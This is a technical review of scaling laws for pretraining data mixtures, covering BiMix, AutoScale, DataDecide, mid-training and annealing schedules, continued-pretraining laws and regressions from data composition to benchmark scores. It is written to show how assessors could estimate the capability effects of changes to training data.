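The team found this form by plotting the loss against one quantity at a time. With the number of steps fixed, the logarithm of the loss fell linearly with the logarithm of the share. With the share fixed, the loss fell as a power law in the number of steps toward a nonzero floor. The curves for different shares had the same form but were shifted up or down, so the team multiplied the two effects together.

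The law needs only five constants per domain, or 110 for the Pile's 22 domains, and the same constants apply to every length of training. It needs so few because it leaves out the other domains when predicting the loss on each one. For example, it predicts the same loss on biology whether the extra biology papers replaced chemistry papers or film reviews. It also predicts an infinite loss on any domain absent from the training data, which is why Ye and colleagues rejected power laws.

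The Alibaba team reports a mean error below 0.2 percent when predicting the final loss of its models, which had the same architecture as DoReMi's 280M models. This test was easy because the team fitted the law to losses recorded every 5 billion tokens up to about 95 billion, then predicted the loss at 100 billion. In a harder test, it fitted the law to four mixtures and predicted the losses on two others throughout training. The law accounted for 97 percent of the variation on average for the Pile and 99 percent for SlimPajama, but only 79 percent on the worst domain. Most of that variation is the ordinary fall in loss during training, so these figures are weak evidence that the law can predict the difference in loss between two mixtures.

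When Shukor and colleagues tested both laws on unseen mixtures with 200-million-parameter models, *BiMix*'s law had errors of 0.54 to 2.26 percent, and their own additive law had errors of 0.15 to 0.26 percent. They attribute the gap to the missing domains. For an assessor, *BiMix*'s law is more useful for thinking about shares and training length together than for forecasting.

### Converting a change of mixture into extra training

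Assessors and regulators are used to thinking about scale, so it would help to express a change of mixture as an equivalent increase in training. *BiMix*'s law allows this if the constant C is negligible. The loss is then

$$L = K\, r^{-\alpha} s^{-\beta}$$

where K combines A and B. Suppose the developer multiplies the domain's share by c. To find the factor m by which a longer run at the old share would reach the same loss, set the two losses equal:

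$$K (cr)^{-\alpha} s^{-\beta} = K r^{-\alpha} (ms)^{-\beta} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m = c^{\alpha/\beta}$$

The Alibaba team doesn't publish its fitted exponents, so α = 0.1 and β = 0.2 are illustrative values here. With these values, quadrupling a domain's share has the same effect as doubling the length of training, and raising biology from 3 to 6 percent has the same effect as training for 41 percent longer. If the two exponents were equal, only the total number of biology tokens would matter. When α is smaller than β, training longer helps more than raising the share by the same factor. This makes sense if other domains also teach the model some biology, since a longer run includes more data from every domain.

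Some constants leave this conversion intact. If the law had a fixed irreducible loss added at the front, it would appear on both sides of the equation and cancel. The constant C does not cancel, because a larger share shrinks it and a longer run leaves it alone. With C included, the condition becomes

$$m^{-\beta} = c^{-\alpha} - (1 - c^{-\alpha})\,q, \qquad q = \frac{C}{B s^{-\beta}}$$

Here q is the part of the loss that longer training can't remove, divided by the part that it can. For a fourfold rise in share and the same exponents:

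| q | Equivalent increase in training length |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times |
| 1 | 4.5 times |
| 3 | 38 times |
| 6.7 or more | No length is enough |

A large model near the end of training has a high q. Chinchilla's data term was 0.16, so if its total loss was about 2, q was above 11. With these exponents, no amount of further training on the old mixture would match the effect of quadrupling the share. The simple conversion is therefore reliable only early in training, while most of the loss is still removable.

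The additive law gives a conversion too. Suppose a change of mixture lowers the loss by 0.03 at every scale. With the standard law's published constants, the increase in training tokens that would lower the loss equally depends on how long the run already is:

| Tokens in the run | Data term | Equivalent increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 0.54 | 1.2 times |
| 1.4 trillion | 0.16 | 2.1 times |
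| 15 trillion | 0.08 | 4.8 times |

The same improvement in loss equals more extra training in a longer run, because each further token lowers the loss less. Once the improvement exceeds the data term, extending the run can never match it. These constants describe an average loss on one particular mixture, so they would differ for a specialised domain, but the pattern would be the same. An assessor who converts a data change into extra training therefore has to specify the length of the run.

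### AutoScale: the best mixture moves with the amount of data

*AutoScale* assumes, in its basic form, that each domain contributes separately to the average loss and that its contribution falls as a power of the number of tokens from that domain. The best mixture for a total of N tokens then minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \beta_i N_i^{-\gamma_i} \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{m} N_i = N$$

At the minimum, adding one token brings the same benefit whichever domain it comes from, since otherwise the developer could improve the mixture by replacing a token from one domain with a token from another. The benefit of additional tokens falls faster in domains with a larger exponent γ_i, so domains with smaller exponents should get a growing share of the mixture as the total number of tokens grows.

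The formula also implies a shortcut. If a developer knows the best allocation for two small totals, multiplying each domain's tokens by its own growth factor again gives the best allocation for a larger total. Here is an invented example with an encyclopedia and a web crawl:

| | First total | Second total | Growth factor | Projected third total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 100M tokens | 180M | 1.8 | 324M |
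| Web crawl | 200M tokens | 420M | 2.1 | 882M |
| Encyclopedia's share | 33% | 30% | | 27% |

To find the two small allocations, *AutoScale* trains one model on a starting mixture and two more for each domain, one with three times that domain's data and one with a third of it. With seven domains, this takes 15 runs at each of the two totals. *AutoScale* then fits a curve for each domain that allows for what the model learns about that domain from the others.

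The team tested this on RedPajama with a 774-million-parameter model. Mixtures chosen at 0.3 billion and 1.2 billion tokens each did best at the scale where the team had chosen them:

| Mixture | Perplexity after 0.3B tokens | Perplexity after 1.2B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 48.04 | 28.11 |
| Chosen at 0.3B tokens | 46.13 | 27.09 |
| Chosen at 1.2B tokens | 46.31 | 26.97 |

The order does reverse, as the theory predicts, but the differences are small. At 1.2 billion tokens, the mixture chosen on a quarter of the data still gave about nine-tenths of the improvement over equal shares. Shukor and colleagues found similarly small differences in their multimodal experiments. Their joint law predicted that longer runs would need less interleaved data and larger models more text, yet the additive law's single mixture worked about as well. Zhou and colleagues saw a far larger shift,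 but their experiments had to repeat data from a scarce domain. Where text is plentiful, the best mixture seems to change slowly with scale, at least over the modest ranges researchers have tested.

*AutoScale* also projected mixtures for 3 billion and 10 billion tokens from runs of up to 0.6 billion. In the 10-billion-token run, perplexity fell at least 28 percent faster than with any rival mixture. The average hid large differences between domains and would have misled an assessor interested in code. At 3 billion tokens, the projected mixture gave a lower perplexity than equal shares on C4 (34.2 against 40.3) but a higher one on GitHub (7.5 against 5.8). The model trained on equal shares also had 30 percent more tokens, which helped it a little on both.

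Wikipedia and scientific papers made up large shares of the best mixtures at the smallest scales, but their benefits shrank quickly as scale increased, while web crawls kept helping. If this holds for biology papers, a small experiment would overstate how much extra biology data helps a large model. The team cautions that its projections don't prove that each mixture is best at its scale. The longest run used 10 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the number used to train Chinchilla.

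*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* gives two reasons why the best mixture should depend on scale. The first is that skills compete for a model's capacity. A model learns the most common skills first, so raising one domain's share can displace another's specialised skills, and a larger model has more room for both. The second is that, even for skills within the model's capacity, the loss depends on how often the model has seen each one. Harder domains need more examples, so the best mixture shifts towards them.

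### DataDecide: how often small models pick the right data

Even an accurate forecast can lead to the wrong choice between two similar datasets. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured such choices directly. At Ai2, they trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points for each combination of corpus and size. Some corpora were well-known web collections, and others were variants of them, including a collection with its code removed, versions with stricter quality filters, and blends of two collections in different proportions.

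DataDecide tested whether comparing small models could predict which of two corpora would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. Across all pairs of corpora, comparing models with 150 million parameters gave the right prediction about 80 percent of the time, and these models took about 2 percent as much compute to train. Guessing would be right half the time.

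This is well below what Liu and colleagues' results suggest. Their rank correlation of 0.97 corresponds to ranking somewhat more than 90 percent of pairs correctly, if the losses are roughly normally distributed. But they predicted the loss on one kind of text for very different mixtures, while Magnusson and colleagues predicted test scores, which are noisier. Scores varied even between 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same corpus, with only the random starting point and the order of the data changed. For some corpora, the standard deviation between such runs was as high as 2 percentage points on most tests.

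Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways to extrapolate from several small model sizes. The default method fitted a power law from compute to loss for each corpus, then an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy. None of the eight led to better decisions than ranking the corpora at a single size with the same compute. In principle, extrapolation should do better whenever one corpus starts behind and later overtakes another, because a ranking at one size can't show that change. The fitted trends often crossed, but the team could not easily tell real crossings from noise.

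Accuracy also varied by subject, even with the same models and data. Small models predicted the winner on school science questions with very little compute. On two coding tests, they were hardly better than chance until the team replaced their scores with the probability the models gave to the correct answer, which raised the share of correct decisions to about 80 percent. The same change did not help on two mathematics tests.

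### How the settings of the small models change the ranking

Magnusson and colleagues set the learning rate by model size and used the same rate for every corpus at a given size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that such comparisons are misleading because developers tune the learning rate and other settings to the data before they train a large model. It is more useful to know which data would be best after that tuning.

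One study trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web collection and on a version of it with more duplicates removed. At one ordinary learning rate, the original collection gave lower loss and better test scores. At a slightly higher rate, the version with more duplicates removed did better on both measures. The only change was the learning rate, which many researchers would choose by habit.

A single training step shows how this can happen. If the learning rate is η, the gradient of the training loss is g, and the gradient of the loss on held-out text is g_val, the step changes the held-out loss by approximately

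$$\Delta L \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{val}} \cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

where H describes how the held-out loss curves. The first term measures how well the two gradients align, much as DoGE's score does. The second grows with the square of the learning rate, so at ordinary rates it can reverse the order of two datasets.

Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. They tested this on 23 training datasets that differed in their domains, filters and removal of duplicates. With a very low rate, the 125-million-parameter models' ranking of the datasets correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from 1-billion-parameter models whose settings they had tuned separately for each dataset.

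This remedy is better suited to choosing data than to forecasting. A model trained at such a low learning rate learns slowly and ends with an unrealistically high loss, so the gaps between datasets may be very different from those in a properly trained model. To predict the size of a change, an assessor still needs ordinary runs and a scaling law. Two developers could also report opposite effects for the same change in data because their small models used different learning rates, so an assessor should ask whether the predicted effect holds under different settings.

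### The distance to a frontier model

The largest of these tests is Shukor and colleagues' forecast for multimodal models with 8 billion parameters and up to 160 billion training tokens. Each of the longest runs took about 8 × 10²¹ operations by the 6ND approximation. For models trained only on text, the largest test was at 3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, or about 2 × 10²¹ operations. Developers may have checked larger forecasts privately.

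Chinchilla, a 2022 model, took about 75 times as much compute as the 8-billion-parameter test. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 1,300 times as many as the test. Leading developers seldom disclose their training compute, but the frontier models of 2026 almost certainly exceed that threshold, some probably by a wide margin.

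The tests spanned much smaller gaps in compute. The 8-billion-parameter models used about 14 times as much compute as the largest run used to fit their law, and the 3-billion-parameter language models used about five times as much. An assessor using these laws for a frontier model would be extrapolating about a hundred times further than the multimodal test did, even starting from its largest models.

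The tests also assumed that no text repeats, but text from a specialised domain probably would repeat in a run of many trillions of tokens. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* includes repetition in its law, but in its experiments on languages the researchers fitted the law to models with 101 to 340 million parameters and used it to predict one with 539 million.

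## Changing the mixture late in training

Nearly all of the laws described so far assume that the mixture stays the same throughout training. Developers now often change it near the end, in a phase called mid-training, by giving selected data a larger share. Many also lower the learning rate towards zero in this phase, which is called annealing. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes the usual mixture as high-quality general text blended with question-and-answer pairs, instructions and other specialised data. The change can be drastic. In the mid-training of the open model *ZGCM-1* (2026), data from the earlier pretraining phase made up only 13 percent of the first stage and 9 percent of the last.

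### The same overall share on two schedules

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens, of which 2 percent are biology. Biology could make up 2 percent of the data throughout, or the developer could save most of it for the last 5 percent of the run:

| Phase | All tokens | Biology tokens | Biology's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main phase | 9.5 trillion | 50 billion | 0.5% |
| Last phase | 500 billion | 150 billion | 30% |
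| Whole run | 10 trillion | 200 billion | 2% |

If the last phase takes up a fraction f of the run, and the domain's share is h₁ before it and h₂ during it, the overall share is

$$h = (1-f)\,h_1 + f\,h_2$$

A law that uses only the overall share would predict the same loss on biology for both schedules.

Late tokens can affect the final model more or less than early ones. Later training partly overwrites what the model learned earlier, which gives late data more influence, but each step moves the parameters less as the learning rate falls, which gives late data less influence. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over the whole run, the last 5 percent of steps account for only 0.25 percent of the sum of all the learning rates. If it stays constant until the last 5 percent and then falls linearly to zero, they account for 2.6 percent, about ten times as much.

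*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measured the balance between these effects in models with 610 million parameters. The researchers computed a finished model's loss on each batch it had trained on, in training order. A low loss meant the model had retained that batch well. High-quality data helped most when they placed it where this loss was lowest, which was not always the end of the run.

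The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two learning-rate schedules, each with and without more curated data in the last 10 percent of training. One schedule kept the learning rate constant until that last phase, then lowered it. With the curated data, this schedule gave the best benchmark score of the four runs. The other schedule lowered the rate gradually along a cosine curve, and adding the curated data slightly reduced its score. The team suspects that the model needed time to adapt to the new data and that the learning rate was already too low.

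The stage of training also affects which text is useful. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), researchers resumed training from checkpoints (saved copies of the model) a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a run. From each checkpoint, they added 10 percentage points to the share of text that a reference model had learned at a particular stage. Text helped most when the reference model had learned it at about the stage the new model had reached. Specialist biology that a model learns late might therefore help more near the end of a run than at the start.

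### Upsampling domains in the last part of a 7B run

In *Does your data spark joy?*, Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024) tested a late change on models large enough to show its effect on difficult tests. At Databricks, they trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens and switched to a different mixture for the last part of the run. They chose both mixtures by rules of thumb. The last column shows the overall shares when the switch came after 80 percent of the tokens.

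| Category | Base mixture | Late mixture | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large web crawls, lightly filtered | 34.4% | 0% | 27.5% |
| Smaller web crawls, more heavily filtered | 36.7% | 30% | 35.4% |
| Domain-specific sources, such as Wikipedia | 7.2% | 35% | 12.7% |
| Code | 21.8% | 35% | 24.4% |

They also varied the length of the late phase. GSM8K tests models on school mathematics word problems, and HumanEval tests them on writing short programs.

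| Test | No late phase | Last 5% | Last 10% | Last 20% | Last 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 35.7 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 42.6 | 41.8 |
| GSM8K | 14.7 | 17.0 | 20.5 | 23.0 | 24.6 |
| HumanEval | 17.2 | 18.5 | 20.4 | 23.4 | 24.2 |
| Language understanding | 61.5 | 61.1 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Average over six groups of tests | 35.4 | 37.6 | 38.5 | 39.3 | 38.9 |

Mathematics and programming scores kept improving as the late phase grew longer, but the MMLU score peaked when that phase was 10 percent of the run, and the overall average peaked at 20 percent. Blakeney and colleagues recommend a late phase of 10 to 20 percent of the run.

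The 5 percent column is the most worrying for an assessor, because someone who compared only the overall mixtures would have seen hardly any difference between the two models. In that run, domain-specific sources rose only from 7.2 to 8.6 percent of all tokens, and no category's overall share changed by more than 2 percentage points, yet the MMLU score rose by 4.5 points.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because a longer late phase also means more domain-specific data in total. The team trained no model on 12.7 percent domain-specific data throughout, and doesn't rule out that some other fixed mixture would do as well. The jump in MMLU might also depend on how far training had progressed when the mixture changed. After half a trillion tokens of the base mixture, a model of this size scored 24.7 percent, no better than guessing. The model was probably just becoming able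 to answer multiple-choice questions at the time of the change.

Blakeney and colleagues also tested removing the mathematical datasets from a late phase covering the last 10 percent of the run. The GSM8K score fell from 20.5 to 11.4 percent, below the 14.7 percent of the model with no late phase. They conclude that these datasets account for most of the model's mathematical ability. But MMLU also fell, from 43.2 to 29.7 percent, and reading comprehension fell from 43.4 to 26.5 percent. Either the datasets taught much more than mathematics or scores vary a good deal between runs. The team doesn't report the repeated runs needed to tell which.

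The test does show how to measure a dataset's effect on a model that already has the relevant skill. Each comparison repeats only a tenth of the training run, and the model, unlike a small proxy, scores well enough on difficult benchmarks for researchers to detect a change.

### Llama 3's mixture and its annealing test

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the mixture for a much larger model, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The mixture was about 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent text in languages other than English. To choose these proportions, Meta trained several small models on each candidate mixture, used the results to predict how a large model would perform, and then trained a larger model on the best candidate to check it.

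Meta changed the mixture during training, so the four percentages don't describe the whole run. It increased the shares of non-English text and mathematics, added more recent web pages, and cut data it had come to see as lower quality. It gives no figures for these changes. It then trained on about 800 billion tokens to extend the length of text the model could handle, and finally annealed the model on a mixture with more of Meta's best data.

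According to the paper, annealing used the last 40 million tokens. This is probably a misprint for 40 billion, because each step used 16 million tokens by then, so annealing would have lasted fewer than three steps. Even 40 billion tokens would be only 0.26 percent of the run. A domain that filled 30 percent of such a phase would add less than 0.1 percentage points to its overall share.

Meta tested annealing on data that included the training questions from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of competition problems. On separate questions from the same tests, the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0 percent on GSM8K and 6.4 percent on MATH, while the 405-billion-parameter model barely improved. Meta attributes this to the larger model already reasoning well enough without such examples. The larger model also had less room to improve on GSM8K, but that explanation is less convincing for MATH,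 on which its finished chat version scored 73.8 percent.

An assessor who used the small model as a proxy would have predicted a large gain for the large one. But this was an extreme case, because practice questions match the test far more closely than ordinary mathematical text does. Meta left the practice questions out of the real annealing data to keep the tests meaningful.

Meta also used annealing to judge small specialised datasets. It took a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model and lowered its learning rate to zero over 40 billion tokens, 30 percent of them from the new dataset and 70 percent from the usual mixture. This took less compute than fitting a scaling law for every dataset.

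### More data cannot make up for a late start

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) tested timing more directly. The researchers trained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, starting with general web text and mixing in specialised data from a chosen point in training. They then fine-tuned each model on a small dataset and measured its loss on held-out examples of the same kind.

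For the largest model, making code 20 percent of the mixture from 12.6 billion tokens onwards lowered the loss on Python from 2.17 to 1.89. Mathematical data did not change the loss on Python but lowered the loss on GSM8K from 0.94 to 0.85. The gains were larger when the added data resembled the fine-tuning data more closely than web text did. A comparison of token frequencies predicted the gains well for the smallest models (a correlation of 0.87) and less well for larger ones. An assessor could make the same comparison between a developer's new data and a set of virology protocols without training a model.

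They then varied the starting point and the share of code for the two smallest models. The last column assumes that each run continued to 128 billion tokens.

| Start of code data | Share from then on | Code tokens by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 42 billion tokens | 10% | 8.6 billion |
| 63 billion tokens | 20% | 13.0 billion |
| 84 billion tokens | 30% | 13.2 billion |

The loss on code rose down the table, even though the model saw more code. When code was added early, the highest share tested, 80 percent, worked best. When it was added after 105 billion tokens, 80 percent did substantially worse than 10 percent, despite supplying eight times as much code. A law based on the total amount of code would have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

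Liu, Neubig and Xiong suggest that late in training a model is no longer flexible enough to absorb so much new material. The learning rate is probably part of the reason, because they lowered it along a cosine curve, which typically brings it below a fifth of its peak by 105 billion tokens. Blakeney and colleagues lowered theirs slowly towards the end, which may be why their late phase worked so well with 35 percent code. The models also differed in size by a factor of at least 40, so the learning rate schedule may not fully explain the difference.

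### The D-CPT law for continued pretraining

In continued pretraining, a developer trains a finished model further on next-token prediction, usually with text from a chosen domain. Anyone with enough computing power can do this to a model whose parameters are public. The developer normally mixes in some general text, because training on the domain alone makes the model worse at other things.

Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, extended the standard scaling law to predict both effects of the mixture. The name stands for domain-specific continual pre-training, and the formula is

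$$L(N,D,r) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,r^{\eta}}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{C}{(r+\epsilon)^{\gamma}}$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the continued training, and r is a share of the new data. The remaining symbols are fitted constants. The researchers fit the formula once for the loss on the domain, with r as the domain's share, and again for the loss on general text, with r as the share of general text. To forecast the effect of 30 percent chemistry, a developer sets r to 0.3 in the chemistry version and 0.7 in the general one.

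The last term is steepest when r is near zero, much like the mixture term in Shukor and colleagues' laws, so the general loss rises sharply only when very little general text remains. The factor r^η makes additional tokens more useful when more of them come from the text that the loss measures. If the domain's share is zero, the term that contains D disappears, and the formula predicts the same loss on the domain however long training continues. It therefore ignores anything the model might learn about chemistry from further general text. The formula also can't describe the starting model, since the predicted loss becomes infinite as D approaches zero, so an assessor would have to measure that model's loss directly.

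Que and colleagues fitted the law to models from the Qwen 1.5 series with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters, using nine mixtures for each of six domains: code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music and medicine. They measured error with the Huber loss, which resembles squared error for small misses but penalises large ones less. Averaged over the domains, it was 0.005 for general text and 0.016 for the domains. The law accounted for 99.7 percent of the variation for general text and 98.0 percent for the domains. When they held out some model sizes, amounts of data or mixtures and predicted those, it still accounted for 97 to 99.6 percent of the variation for general text and 91 to 97 percent for the domains.

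They also used the law to choose a mixture. For a 1.8-billion-parameter model and 10 billion tokens, they asked how much chemistry the new data could contain if the general loss was to rise by no more than 3 percent. The answer was 92.4 percent:

| | Before | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on general text | 2.860 | 2.946 | 2.945 |
| Loss on chemistry | – | 1.728 | 1.729 |

Another test fixed the music data at 5 billion tokens and varied only the amount of general text mixed with it. The best music share under the law was 73.2 percent, with a predicted loss on music of 0.733. The measured loss was 0.731, the lowest of the ten shares tested. At a share of 20 percent, the same amount of music gave a loss of 0.749. But the match was partly luck. Between shares of 71 and 73.2 percent, the measured loss dropped by 0.008, far more than it would on a smooth curve, so the noise is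 larger than the error in the prediction.

### Transferring the law to a new domain

Fitting the law for each new domain takes many training runs. Que and colleagues therefore made a version that covers several domains by adding a term F/K^μ, where K describes how easily a model learns the domain. They estimate K from the model's initial loss on the domain and how quickly that loss falls early in training. For a new domain, this takes about 1 percent of the compute needed to fit the law from scratch.

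They fitted this version to four domains and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 15 ways of dividing the six. It accounted for 99 percent of the variation in general loss and 86 percent of the variation in domain loss. The figure for domain loss fell to 59 percent when they estimated K from only the starting loss or only its early decline.

This version is less useful for comparing mixtures than one might expect from the 86 percent. The new term shifts the whole curve up or down without changing its shape, so for a given model size and number of tokens, the formula predicts the same fall in loss from raising a domain's share from 3 to 6 percent for music as for chemistry. An assessor could use it to estimate the loss on virology after continued pretraining, but not to find out whether a larger share lowers the loss more for virology than for other domains.

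### The critical mixture ratio

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CMR Scaling Law*, asked how large a domain's share of the data can be before continued pretraining damages the model's general ability. When training on the new data begins, the loss on general text usually rises and later starts to fall. They call a share feasible if the general loss ends no more than 0.05 above its starting value and, roughly speaking, has passed its peak before training ends. The critical mixture ratio is the largest feasible share, which is different from the minimum share a model needs to memorise facts.

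At SenseTime, they trained four models on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, English and code, then continued for 20 billion tokens with different shares of financial text. From the fitted loss curves they estimated the critical ratio for each:

| Parameters | Critical share of financial text |
|---|---|
| 460 million | 29.8% |
| 940 million | 34.9% |
| 1.6 billion | 41.4% |
| 3.1 billion | 47.8% |

Larger models could take a larger share, probably because they have more capacity for new material alongside the old. For the smallest model, the critical share of academic papers was 36.7 percent, higher than for finance. Papers already made up about a tenth of its original training data and finance less, so the papers were less of a change. For a fixed model size, the ratio also rises with the number of tokens T in the continued training:

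$$R_{\mathrm{CMR}} = a\,T^{\,s} + b$$

Here a, s and b are fitted constants. Gu and colleagues don't offer a way to predict the ratio for a large model from small models, and they measured only losses, not performance on tasks.

The critical ratio is not a fixed property of a model. Que and colleagues allowed 92 percent chemistry text in a 1.8-billion-parameter model, more than twice the 41 percent financial text that Gu and colleagues found for a model of nearly the same size. The two studies used different domains, models and training lengths, and they also set the ratio by different rules. Que and colleagues let the general loss rise by 0.086 and didn't require it to start falling again. A developer who wants only a specialist model could ignore the general loss altogether, so an assessor can't treat the ratio as a limit on how much specialist text a developer will use.

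If a developer stays just below the ratio, the loss on general text rises by at most 0.05, so an assessor who repeats only broad tests could miss a large gain on the domain.

### What an assessor needs to know about timing

*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) reports an open French–English model's GSM8K score after each phase of pretraining. The score was 8.4 percent after the main phase, 6.7 percent after a phase that extended the length of text the model could handle, and 23.5 percent after annealing with more high-quality and mathematical data. A test just before annealing would have given less than a third of the final score. If the last phase had contained virology instead of mathematics, an assessment before that phase could have missed a dangerous ability.

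An assessor therefore needs each phase's data mixture and token count, its starting and ending learning rates, and the exact checkpoint the developer submitted for testing. Published reports often leave out some of this. *Made in Hungary* (2026), a review of Hungarian language models, notes that one team repeated parts of its data but didn't make clear whether it spread its sources evenly through training or used them in consecutive blocks.

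If the last phase hasn't started yet, a short trial from the latest checkpoint is probably a better guide than any of these formulas. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared four mixtures for Steerling-8B, training on each for 10 billion tokens before a 150-billion-token phase. Only a mixture with extra code improved the model on every benchmark, so that mixture was used for the full phase. An assessor could ask for a similar trial of the planned mixture and test the resulting model on virology. But the trial would use only a fifteenth of the planned data and lower the learning rate much faster, so the assessor should still test the finished model.

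## From the composition of the data to benchmark scores

Most of the formulas described so far predict a loss, but people usually judge a model by its benchmark scores. One way to predict those scores is to look for a statistical relation between data composition and scores across released models. Another is to predict the loss and then convert it into a score.

### Predicting the scores of 92 open models

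In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) trained a regression to predict a model's scores on 12 benchmarks from its size, number of training tokens, architecture and data composition. They used data on 92 open models from 2019 to 2024, with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. All were base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further to follow instructions.

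Composition was the hardest of these to establish, because few developers release their training data. The team took the percentages of web text, code, books, reference works and academic text from papers and model pages. They also had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 passages from an empty prompt, because unprompted text tends to resemble a model's training data. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, sorted the passages into categories. A human annotator agreed with its choice on 86 percent of 258 test documents.

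The team checked the second method on models trained on three open collections. The correlation between a domain's share of the passages and its share of the real data was 0.92 for web text, 0.83 for reference works, 0.82 for academic text, 0.68 for code and 0.37 for books. An assessor with access to a base model could therefore roughly estimate an undisclosed mixture. But the categories are too broad to reveal a change in the amount of virology, which would be a small part of the academic text.

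The regression used decision trees, as RegMix does. The team compared a version that used only model size and number of tokens with one that also used whichever other features reduced its error. The table shows the average error in percentage points for seven benchmarks.

| Test | Always guessing the median score | Size and tokens | With added features | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
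| LAMBADA | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 28% |
| HellaSwag | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 19% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 17% |
| ARC-Challenge (difficult school science) | 13.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 16% |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 16% |
| HumanEval | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 14% |
| MMLU | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 11% |

The added features reduced the error by 3 to 28 percent, depending on the benchmark. Only part of this improvement comes from data composition, because the added features also describe the architecture. For LAMBADA, the regression used the share of code and one detail of how the model's layers compute their output. For MMLU, most of the added features were architectural. The team also seems to have selected the features using the same models it used to measure the errors, which would make the improvement look larger than it is.

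The regression's remaining errors are also large compared with the effect of a typical change in data. Its average error on MMLU is 3.5 points, while Wettig and colleagues raised the MMLU score by only 2 points with a mixture chosen for that test.

The share of code was among the most influential features apart from scale. Models trained on more than about 20 to 25 percent code tended to do better on HumanEval and worse on LAMBADA, HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues put the best compromise between code and natural language performance at 15 to 25 percent code, and the best share for natural language alone at about 8 percent.

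### What the regression cannot separate

Because of confounding, a regression can predict scores well and still be wrong about what happens when a developer changes the data. Suppose well-funded developers use more academic text and also filter their web pages more carefully, and only the filtering improves scores. Models trained on more academic text would then have higher scores, and a regression that did not include filtering would predict those scores correctly. But it would also wrongly predict that adding academic text alone raises scores.

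Confounding could arise in many ways among the 92 models. Several of the code-heavy ones, such as Salesforce's CodeGen models, are specialized, and their developers were not aiming for high scores on everyday English. Newer models differ from older ones in data, architecture and length of training at once. Developers are also more likely to release a model that turned out well.

The number of independent mixtures is also much smaller than 92. Seventeen of the models belong to the Pythia family, whose developers trained them on either the Pile or a version of it with duplicates removed. The team tested the regression by repeatedly holding out a third of the models, but doesn't mention keeping models from the same family together. If the team split families, the regression often predicted a model's score after being fitted to a very similar one, which is easier than predicting the score of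 a new developer's model.

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that causal claims need experiments, and ran some small ones. They trained models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures for 10 billion tokens, and measured the loss on benchmark answers because the models were too weak for differences in accuracy to mean much. The results for code broadly matched the regression. The regression had also associated web-like output with lower scores on TruthfulQA, but the experimental evidence for this was mixed. Accuracy fell as the share of web text grew, but one measure of loss was slightly better at 50 percent web text than at 30 percent. The runs covered only the first tenth of their learning-rate schedule, so they are weak evidence about fully trained models.

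### A controlled experiment on code

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) at Cohere varied the data directly in *To Code, or Not to Code?*. They trained 64 models, including six that differed only in their share of code. Each of the six had 470 million parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens, and the rest of its data was text from which the team had removed code. The table shows changes in score as percentages of the no-code model's score, not as percentage points.

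| Share of code | Reasoning in natural language | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | Still about as good | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

Scores on programming tests rose linearly with the share of code. They were zero with no code and 2.6 times as high at 100 percent code as at 25 percent. Raising the share of code therefore improved one ability steadily, improved another before harming it, and harmed a third from the start.

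Every run had the same number of tokens, so the extra code replaced text. At 75 percent code, the model was trained on 50 billion tokens of text instead of 200 billion. The loss of text containing the tested facts probably explains most of the fall in world-knowledge scores. A developer who kept all the text and trained for longer on additional code might see no such decline.

The 92-model regression found a penalty for natural language above 25 percent code, but in Aryabumi and colleagues' experiment, reasoning scores held up with as much as 75 percent code. This suggests that part of the penalty came from other features of code-heavy models. However, the two studies averaged different tests, and Liu, Bertsch and colleagues' own small runs also favoured much less code. Aryabumi and colleagues tested nothing between 0 and 25 percent, so their results can't rule out an optimum near 8 percent.

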